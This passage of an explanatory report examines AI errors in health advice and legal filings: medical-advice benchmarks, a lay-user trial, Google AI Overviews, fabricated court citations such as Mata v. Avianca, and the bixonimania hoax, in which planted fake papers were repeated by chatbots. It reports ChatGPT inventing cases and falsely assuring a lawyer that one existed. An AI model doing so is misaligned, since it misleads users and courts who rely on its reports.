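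In one of the cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was that a cautious second attempt with extra medication and a slower drip was reasonable. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, though a layperson would probably find the two equally professional.

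The table shows some of the results by model from *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). It gives the share of cases in which an answer had potential for severe harm.

| System (July 2026 version) | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (for clinicians) | 2.9% |
| OpenEvidence (for clinicians) | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
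| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which retrieve medical literature before answering, did best, but Klaus and MacCarthy point out that the public can't use them.

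Newer models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although with only 100 underlying cases a gap of two or three points means little. The figures also don't show how much models improved over the year. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* gives 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases for GPT-5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. That version counted errors, and one case can contain several, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

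Klaus and MacCarthy write that GPT-5.5's healthcare answers have the potential for severe harm "almost one in ten times". This claim generalises well beyond what was tested, like the overgeneralised summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. The NOHARM cases are ones that puzzled a doctor enough to write to a specialist, so they differ from the questions that people typically ask a chatbot. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe this set of cases and do not measure real-world injury rates.

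The automatic grader was also strict. It often counted an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie less with the model than with a clinician who treats the plan as complete. That defence works for doctors, who can notice that a plan lacks a follow-up visit, but patients usually can't tell that one is missing.

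*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance when it scored six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. Every model did worse on omissions, with average scores from 0.79 to 2.28, against 0.61 or less for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 had almost no harmful advice (0.09) but scored 1.13 for omissions. Claude Opus did the scoring and also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking is less reliable than the overall pattern. Training a model to be cautious may reduce the harmful advice that is easy to spot without reducing omissions.

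### When people do the asking

NOHARM gives the model a full description of the patient, written by a doctor, but people at home have to decide for themselves what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what difference this makes in a randomised trial run from August to October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care, from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted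 site, most often the National Health Service's. Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice for at most two scenarios.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
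| Control group | A little under half | Not significantly different from the model users |

(The study's text gives the control group's advantage in naming conditions as odds 1.76 times as high, which works out at a little under half.)

People with a chatbot were no better than people without one at deciding where to go for help, and they were worse at working out what might be wrong. They were also less likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

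The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they worked alone with the full scenario, so false answers don't seem to be the whole explanation. In conversation with participants, they named one only 66 to 73% of the time, which suggests that they weren't getting the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later.

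The larger drop came between the conversations and participants' final answers. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations on average, but in no more than 34.5% of final answers, so many participants were shown a relevant condition and didn't use it.

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. The conditions that participants then named were right 38.7% of the time, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. Bad suggestions and failed communication both contributed to the errors, since a correct diagnosis is not much use to someone who can't tell it from a wrong one. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

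Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In NOHARM, every model's performance also fell when doctors changed details of a case that should have made no difference.

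The trial's main weakness is that its models are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are several generations behind, and Command R+ was never a popular chatbot. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that users would benefit as much. They have some reason to doubt this, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people did. A newer model that asked better follow-up questions might still close much of the gap, but only another trial with real users could show whether it does.

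The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or press the chatbot harder, but might also be too frightened to think clearly.

In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment than chatbots. The results for those models in late 2024 support this for identifying conditions, but for choosing the level of care they support only the weaker conclusion that the chatbots made no difference.

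### The Guardian's investigation of AI Overviews

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews had given people false and misleading health information. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to keep their weight up. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also mentions bad advice for people with liver disease. The experts warned that such errors could worsen patients' outcomes or increase deaths.

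Google removed some of the health summaries after the investigation, according to an 11 January Guardian story excerpted on pslhub, a patient safety website. The company had described its overviews as "helpful" and "reliable". Removing a summary protects people who type the same question, but the model may still give the same bad advice when someone words the question differently.

A later investigation found that Google's disclaimers did not appear when users first saw the medical advice, according to Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. They came below the overview, in a smaller and lighter font, and Google did not deny this. Google's position was that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. The investigation's finding fits the low rate of safeguards in the pregnancy audit,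 which counted only advice within the answer.

Journalists look for bad examples, so their investigations can't provide an error rate. But they can find individual errors that an average would hide, which matters to a patient with pancreatic cancer who needs one particular answer to be right. The Guardian established that Google showed dangerous advice to the public, but not how many patients followed it or whether anyone became ill as a result.

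### Documented injuries

In the best-known clinical case, a 60-year-old man was poisoned by sodium bromide, which he had used in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT about ways to avoid chloride. He came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations. *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report of the case in August 2025.

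Doctors knew bromide poisoning well in the early 20th century, when many medicines contained bromide. It can cause psychiatric symptoms, tremors, rashes and loss of balance. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* describes these symptoms in its report on an unrelated patient, an 82-year-old man with hallucinations and repeated falls. The condition is now so rare that few people, including doctors, would think of it.

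The evidence that bromide made the younger man ill is strong, and he had been taking it deliberately. The link to ChatGPT is weaker because it depends on his own account, and his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer to a question that didn't mention food. In that case the harm came from missing context, as in many of the Oxford conversations, and a fact-checker might have found nothing false in the reply.

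Case reports can show that an injury is possible but not how common it is, and there is no systematic public record of harms from AI health answers. Harm from delayed care is the most likely to go unrecorded. Someone who stays at home with a dangerous headache because a chatbot suggested rest may never mention the chatbot to a doctor, and the doctor has no particular reason to ask.

Surveys give a hint of how many people might be at risk. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 32% of respondents had turned to AI for health advice, including 16% for mental health. They also cite a West Health-Gallup survey in which 14% said that advice from AI had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money, but the survey can't show how many of these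 people needed a doctor.

Outside the clinic, chatbots have repeated outright inventions, including a made-up disease called bixonimania. No published injury appears to have resulted from that one.

### Compared with what?

People without a chatbot also make mistakes, and so do doctors. Wu and colleagues make this point with the last row of the NOHARM table, which shows that doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. Where patients wait months for a specialist, an imperfect answer might prevent more harm than it causes.

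That comparison is more relevant to doctors than to patients on their own. The benchmark gives credit for actions such as ordering blood tests or prescribing an antibiotic, which most people can't do without a clinician. Someone with no access to a doctor might receive an excellent plan and be unable to follow it.

There is fairly good evidence that AI helps doctors. As part of the NOHARM study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases in April 2026: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, which agrees with the trial of dermatologists by Chanda and colleagues.

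The doctors with AI still scored below many of the models working alone. This doesn't prove that the models are better clinicians, because the scoring rewards complete plans and a busy doctor may not write down every piece of counselling that a model would list. But the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. The doctors exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 in the cases where they used it, and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

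Laypeople in the Oxford trial also failed to use some of the AI's good suggestions, but unlike the doctors, they did no better overall with its help. The doctors had a newer model and knew which details of a case mattered. Either could explain the difference, but nobody has given doctors and laypeople the same test.

How AI answers compare with web search depends on what people would otherwise have read. The Oxford control group did as well as the chatbot users or better, but they had access to the NHS website, which is free and written for patients. People in countries without such a site might benefit more from a chatbot. In the pregnancy audit, Google's featured snippets, an older feature on the same page, were slightly worse than AI Overviews. The snippets were highly relevant 89% of the time, compared with 97% for AI Overviews. They suggested seeing a professional even less often (7%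 against 11%) and linked more often to commercial sites.

Access is probably the strongest argument for these tools, but it has the least direct evidence. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Many must be asking at night or about something that embarrasses them, and some have no doctor to ask. A useful explanation of a test result seldom leads to a case report, so the benefits are at least as hard to count as the injuries. A trial would settle the matter if it gave a current chatbot to people with real symptoms and little access to care, then compared their health months later with that of similar people without one.

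## What happens when invented law reaches the courts?

Legal errors are easier to study than medical ones because judges publish their reasons and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up every case the other side cites. Court decisions are therefore an unusually full public record of invented law, though they include only the errors that somebody caught.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, saying he had sued too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, allows two years. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

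His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT did so in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for "more cases". ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that fitted each request. The lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. In all the research prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz asked for support for one side rather than asking whether the argument was sound.

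Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge couldn't either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a panel of three real appeal judges, one of whom sat on a different court. It first described a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. It also relied on other decisions that did not exist. LoDuca said in his statement to the court that he had been unable to find one of them.

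Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. The reply was that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He first admitted to the court on 25 May that he had used ChatGPT.

On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them send his ruling to Mata and to every real judge named as the author of an invented decision. He didn't order an apology, because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere.

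Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have a basis in existing law, and an invented decision is not existing law. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he needed to find bad faith, not just carelessness, to impose a sanction. He found it in LoDuca's signing without reading a single case and in Schwartz's silence about his failed search. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's challenge or the court's April orders.

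*Mata* was the first such case to become widely known, but according to eDiscovery Today (2025), another US judge had ruled eight days earlier on a filing with several fake citations, which the court suspected came from AI. The plaintiff in that case had no lawyer.

### Why a fake precedent is invented authority

In a common-law system, a higher court's decision is part of the law, so someone who invents a decision misstates the law itself. A made-up precedent therefore does more damage to an answer than a made-up clinical trial, which is false evidence about a drug but doesn't change whether the drug works.

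*Varghese* was an invented decision that contained an invented quotation from a real Supreme Court judgment. It named real judges, which made it look as though qualified people had considered the question and agreed on an answer.

American case citations are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed pattern of volume, series, page, court and year, which a model can fill in with plausible numbers. The same pattern makes invented citations unusually easy to catch, because anyone can look up the cited page. The page cited for *Varghese*, for example, belongs to an unrelated case.

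### What the Charlotin database counts

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 149 cases that June. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin normally lists a decision if a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion. The list omits fake citations that nobody noticed and any that a judge noticed but did not discuss. Coverage is best in the United States, which accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases that Vaquill AI (2026) found listed in October.

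The database has four main categories of error, and a single filing can fall into several:

| Category | What is wrong | How a reader can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case or other source does not exist | Look up the citation |
| False quotes | The source does not contain the quoted words | Search its text |
| Misrepresented | The source does not support the claim | Read it with the argument in mind |
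| Outdated | A court has since overturned the decision | Check the decision's later history |

Of 50 consecutive entries from mid-January 2026, 47 involved something fabricated, nearly always a case, and 24 involved at least one of the other kinds of error. Most of the 50 entries list the AI tool only as "implied" because nobody had identified it.

It can be hard to establish whether AI invented a citation. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found in *State v. Smith* that a criminal appeal brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as the system involved. The court referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel anyway,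 because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

### Is the problem shrinking?

Robert gives counts of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, a fall of 19% from the first to the third. The count for the fourth quarter up to 23 November was 117, which is well below the earlier pace even for 54 of the quarter's 92 days.

The latest figure will almost certainly rise, because decisions take time to reach the database. In about late January 2026 it held 912 decisions, at least 50 of them from that month. The later figures imply that about 944 decisions date from before 2026, which would mean Charlotin added more than 80 older ones after January. Rulings also lag behind the filings they concern, by nearly four months in *Mata*, so some of this year's decline may reflect what people filed last year.

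These are also counts, not rates. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, but the comparison is the more serious weakness, because many lawsuits end without anyone arguing about precedent and nobody checks every citation in the rest. A better denominator would be the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows. If AI use grew in 2026 while the number of caught errors fell, the error rate per AI-assisted filing may have fallen faster than the counts suggest. The counts might also have fallen because judges grew tired of writing about fake citations.

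Charlotin thinks the problem is limited and shrinking. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, which fits the recent improvement in scores on tests of factual recall.

But errors about real cases may be replacing invented cases, a possibility raised in a *Texas Lawyer* headline on 16 November 2026. In February the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A Texas state judge had already dismissed a motion because at least six of the cases it cited did not say what the lawyer claimed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025). In a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer corrected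 a brief by removing the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left in the false statements of law, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

These examples show that subtler errors occur, but not that they are becoming more common. The database can't easily show a trend because it depends on what opponents and judges catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass an automated citation check, and may survive a quick skim because it concerns a related area of law. If filings misdescribed real cases instead of citing invented ones, the database's count would probably fall even if the number of errors stayed the same. To measure the trend, someone would have to take a random sample of filings from each quarter and read every case they cite.

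### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the people courts have caught were representing themselves. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed the database's US entries up to October 2025 and found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals.

The proportion in the United Kingdom is similar. Matthew Lee, a barrister, had collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. About a quarter came from employment tribunals. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group is more prone to errors, since nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

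In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the US firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This is partly because small firms make up much of the American legal profession. Lawyers at small firms also have fewer colleagues to check a brief, and their firms, like Schwartz's, may not pay for the main databases. Greater resources don't remove the risk, though, since two firms in the sample had more than 1,000 lawyers each.

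Someone without a lawyer is less able to catch the error. An experienced lawyer might at least find a decision like *Varghese* strange, but a tenant or a dismissed employee has little to compare it with. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that AI tools have betrayed so many people who can't afford a lawyer.

Judges seem to take this into account. In the same run of January entries, 16 of the 28 cases involving people who represented themselves ended in only a warning, compared with four of the 21 cases involving lawyers. The sample is small, and some of the cases were still open.

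A warning doesn't save the argument, however. One court refused to consider a plaintiff's ChatGPT "Legal Analysis Report" and denied her motion. Another struck out a litigant's filings, and in a third case a judge recommended dismissing the claim for good. Unrepresented people, like lawyers, can also be penalized under Rule 11, and a court in California ordered one unrepresented litigant to pay $500. Some of these people may have had good claims that correct citations would have helped.

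### The duty to check, and what happens to lawyers who don't

Lawyers' professional duties of competence and honesty to the court require them to verify what they file. They can't pass this responsibility on to software, any more than LoDuca could to a colleague of more than 25 years. The Texas judge in the case of the six misdescribed authorities based the expected sanctions on the lawyer's signature, even though he blamed bad AI. Whether the AI company also bears some responsibility is a separate question.

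Sanctions vary widely. In January 2026 a Florida federal court made a lawyer pay $7,000 in costs and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. Other judges that month referred lawyers to their state bar or made them tell the client. An Israeli court denied legal costs to the winning party.

Sometimes the court does very little. In one US appeal, the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Judge Hamilton dissented, arguing that sanctions would be appropriate, as in other recent cases about AI hallucinations.

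Admitting AI use early is the simplest way for lawyers to avoid or reduce a penalty, according to many of the judges in 23 sanctions cases reviewed by the news site Ars Technica (Belanger, 2025, *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*). Some lawyers do the opposite. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side pointed this out, counsel blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, then added others in the brief that acknowledged "a serious error". Counsel cited 23 fake cases in all, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association.

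It is hard to say whether sanctions deter anyone. The number of cases grew enormously after *Mata* received worldwide publicity, and Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. But lawyers' use of AI was also growing, and nobody can count the lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about *Mata*.

### A prosecutor's nonexistent case

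In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision cited a 2024 appeal ruling, *R v J*, three times. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record in October and discovered that the ruling did not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

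The prosecutor said that the citation was a mistake and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in her record weren't in that case either. They asked the High Court to add this to their existing challenge to the prosecution.

The court gave its judgment, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), on 29 October. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference. They considered whether any principle in the record was wrong in law, whatever its supposed source. The boy's counsel accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the whole challenge.

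The judges did not say how the citation arose. The link to AI comes from the Guardian, which reported that it understood the cited case came from an AI response during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI, since search engines show AI summaries even when users don't ask for them.

The court's reasoning makes sense, because a fake citation does not make a correct principle wrong. But the consequences could have been serious, because the state had cited an invented case in deciding whether to put a child on trial. A brief like Schwartz's goes straight to an opponent who wants to find fault with it, whereas this citation sat in an internal record for more than five months, during which a second prosecutor confirmed the decision.

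The CPS said its rules forbid using AI to make legal decisions and require a person to check AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a summary of the Guardian report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. After an internal review, the CPS reminded staff to cite cases only from reliable legal sources. The High Court had warned lawyers in June 2025 that misusing AI could lead to penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

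It was the second such incident to come out at the CPS in 2026. In an extradition appeal, one of its lawyers had cited hallucinated cases, which came to light before the hearing. Legal Futures reports that managers then reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found no similar problems. The review covered only that lawyer, so it doesn't show whether other people who look up cases in a search engine have relied on invented ones.

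In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister in private practice in England relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) counts this among at least 25 court cases affected that year by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee's total of 100 is higher partly because it covers the whole UK, goes back further and includes suspected incidents. Both counts may be well below the true number because the lower courts don't publish many of their decisions.

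### Specialist legal research tools

Legal publishers sell AI research tools that retrieve real cases from databases. This should make invented cases rarer, but the tools can still misdescribe real ones.

The best-known test, which Varun Magesh and colleagues published in 2025, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The test covered Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and the general-purpose model GPT-4. The results were embarrassing because some of the companies had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. But they describe products from 2025 or earlier, and it would be a mistake to apply them to the versions lawyers use now.

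In *Gharavi v. Google*, a federal judge in California found in January 2026 that a declaration cited a nonexistent criminal case because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, a subscription research service. The judge refused to impose sanctions because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. UNC Law Library also cites a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of hallucination by a retrieval-based tool.

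The AI tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three. These counts don't show that Westlaw's tools are safer than ChatGPT or less safe than Lexis's, because they leave out how often lawyers used each tool without trouble.

*Gharavi* suggests that courts may treat a specialist tool differently. Schwartz relied on a chatbot he had learned about from press reports and family members, but a lawyer who takes a citation from a respected legal publisher has a better excuse. The publisher's name could also make checking feel unnecessary, and if lawyers stop reading the cases, a tool that is right nine times out of ten could do more damage than a less accurate one.

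### When a judge relies on an invented case

Courts depend on the opposing side or the judge to catch a bad citation. In one Georgia case, neither did at first, and a lower court issued an order that relied on apparently AI-generated cases. A state appeals court threw out the order in June 2025. According to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025), the lower court's order seems to have been the first known ruling in which someone won with such citations.

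The appeal worked as it should have, but only because the losing party had the means to appeal. When neither side has a lawyer, or only one side turns up, a busy judge may be the only person able to notice invented law. The phrase "frighteningly likely" in Belanger's title is an expert's prediction, and there is no good estimate of how many orders contain invented authority that nobody has found.

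An order like the one in Georgia is worse than a bad brief because it settles the dispute between the parties unless someone overturns it. If an appeals court made the same mistake in a published decision, lower courts would have to follow that decision, and lawyers could cite it as real precedent even though it relied on a fake case.

When a court exposes fake cases, it has to name them, so their names enter legal databases in a genuine judgment. In *Mata*, the lawyers Schwartz's firm hired for the sanctions hearing accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities, but soon caught the mistake. Westlaw and Lexis now label decisions that discuss invented cases. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis warns in its new notice of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and explains that the citations remain in the text because they are relevant to the decision.

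## How does false material come to be repeated as established fact?

Lexis can put a warning on a fake case because a judge has already exposed it. False medical papers seldom come with a warning. In 2024 a researcher in Sweden posted two false papers with plainly worded warnings in them, and chatbots still described the disease in the papers as real.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students where language models get their text and noticed how few knew. She wanted an example they could trace from a passing mention on the web to a chatbot's answer, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink and makes the eyes sore. They wrote blog posts about it and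 then two preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A blog post mentions bixonimania for the first time |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
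| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that recognises the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy. In the next sentence, it calls this impressive, since "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial of "fifty made-up individuals", and its title ends in "r-BS design". Both list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser", as lead author.

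A specialist could have recognised the papers as fake from their technical errors, even without the jokes. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The trial sorts people into skin types with letters as far as Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. The papers also use the ending "-mania" for a condition that turns eyelids pink, whereas doctors use it for psychiatric conditions.

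But nothing in either abstract indicates that anything is made up. Hurried researchers often read no further than the abstract, and anyone who read only these two would have believed that bixonimania affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a trial had found a statistically significant effect.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on the *Nature* report by Chris Stokel-Walker, gives some of the chatbots' answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched. Some of the users' questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

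The answers to questions that didn't name the disease are better evidence. A model asked about an unfamiliar disease may make up a description, as the small models did with the invented syndrome in Mason and Anand's test. But if a model uses the word "bixonimania" when the user hasn't, the word almost certainly came from the planted material.

When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Many real patients would have stopped at conjunctivitis. The published accounts give only examples of answers, so they don't show how often ordinary users would have seen the name.

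Her explanation is that most models are trained on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and that nobody filtered out the fake material. But chatbots that described bixonimania in April had probably found the blog posts through a web search, because developers finish collecting training text months before they release a model, and the first preprint appeared only at the end of that month. Training could have played a larger part later, as newer models learned from text that included the preprints.

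### From preprint to journal

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, from a hospital in the Indian state of Haryana. In a passage about screen time, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and said further research on the mechanism was under way. Their reference list gives the second preprint's full title, including "r-BS design".

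Anyone who had read the preprint would have noticed the made-up participants, so Banchhor and colleagues probably cited it without reading it. It is unclear whether they found it through a chatbot or an ordinary search. The sentence citing it had no effect on their patient data, and their conclusions didn't depend on it.

After the paper came out, anyone who looked up bixonimania could find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made models treat it as more real. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare models' answers before and after publication, so this last step in the loop is the least certain.

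*Cureus* took 16 months to retract the paper. Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's preprint, *Bixonimania*, stayed online for 23 months. The server withdrew it three days after the *Nature* report for "fabricated and non-authentic content", according to the withdrawal notice, and has also taken down the first preprint. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after the *Nature* report, probably because their searches now found articles about the hoax, but a less newsworthy falsehood might never get that kind of publicity.

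### When nobody has written the correction

Before the hoax was exposed, a search for bixonimania would have found little except the planted material. No dermatologist had written that the disease didn't exist, because dermatologists had never heard of it. Researchers call a subject that lacks authoritative information a "data void" (Allaham and Diakopoulos, *Synthetic Sources?*, 2026).

This helps explain how the same chatbots can do well on vaccines, where many pages refute the myths, and still repeat the bixonimania joke as fact. None of the available text on bixonimania contradicted the false claims.

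Clinical wording makes false claims harder to filter out. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar and colleagues, who gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts, including health myths from social media and real hospital discharge notes. The models' safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when the wording was clinical. A preprint about "periorbital hyperpigmentation" uses such wording throughout.

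### The effect of an expert's title

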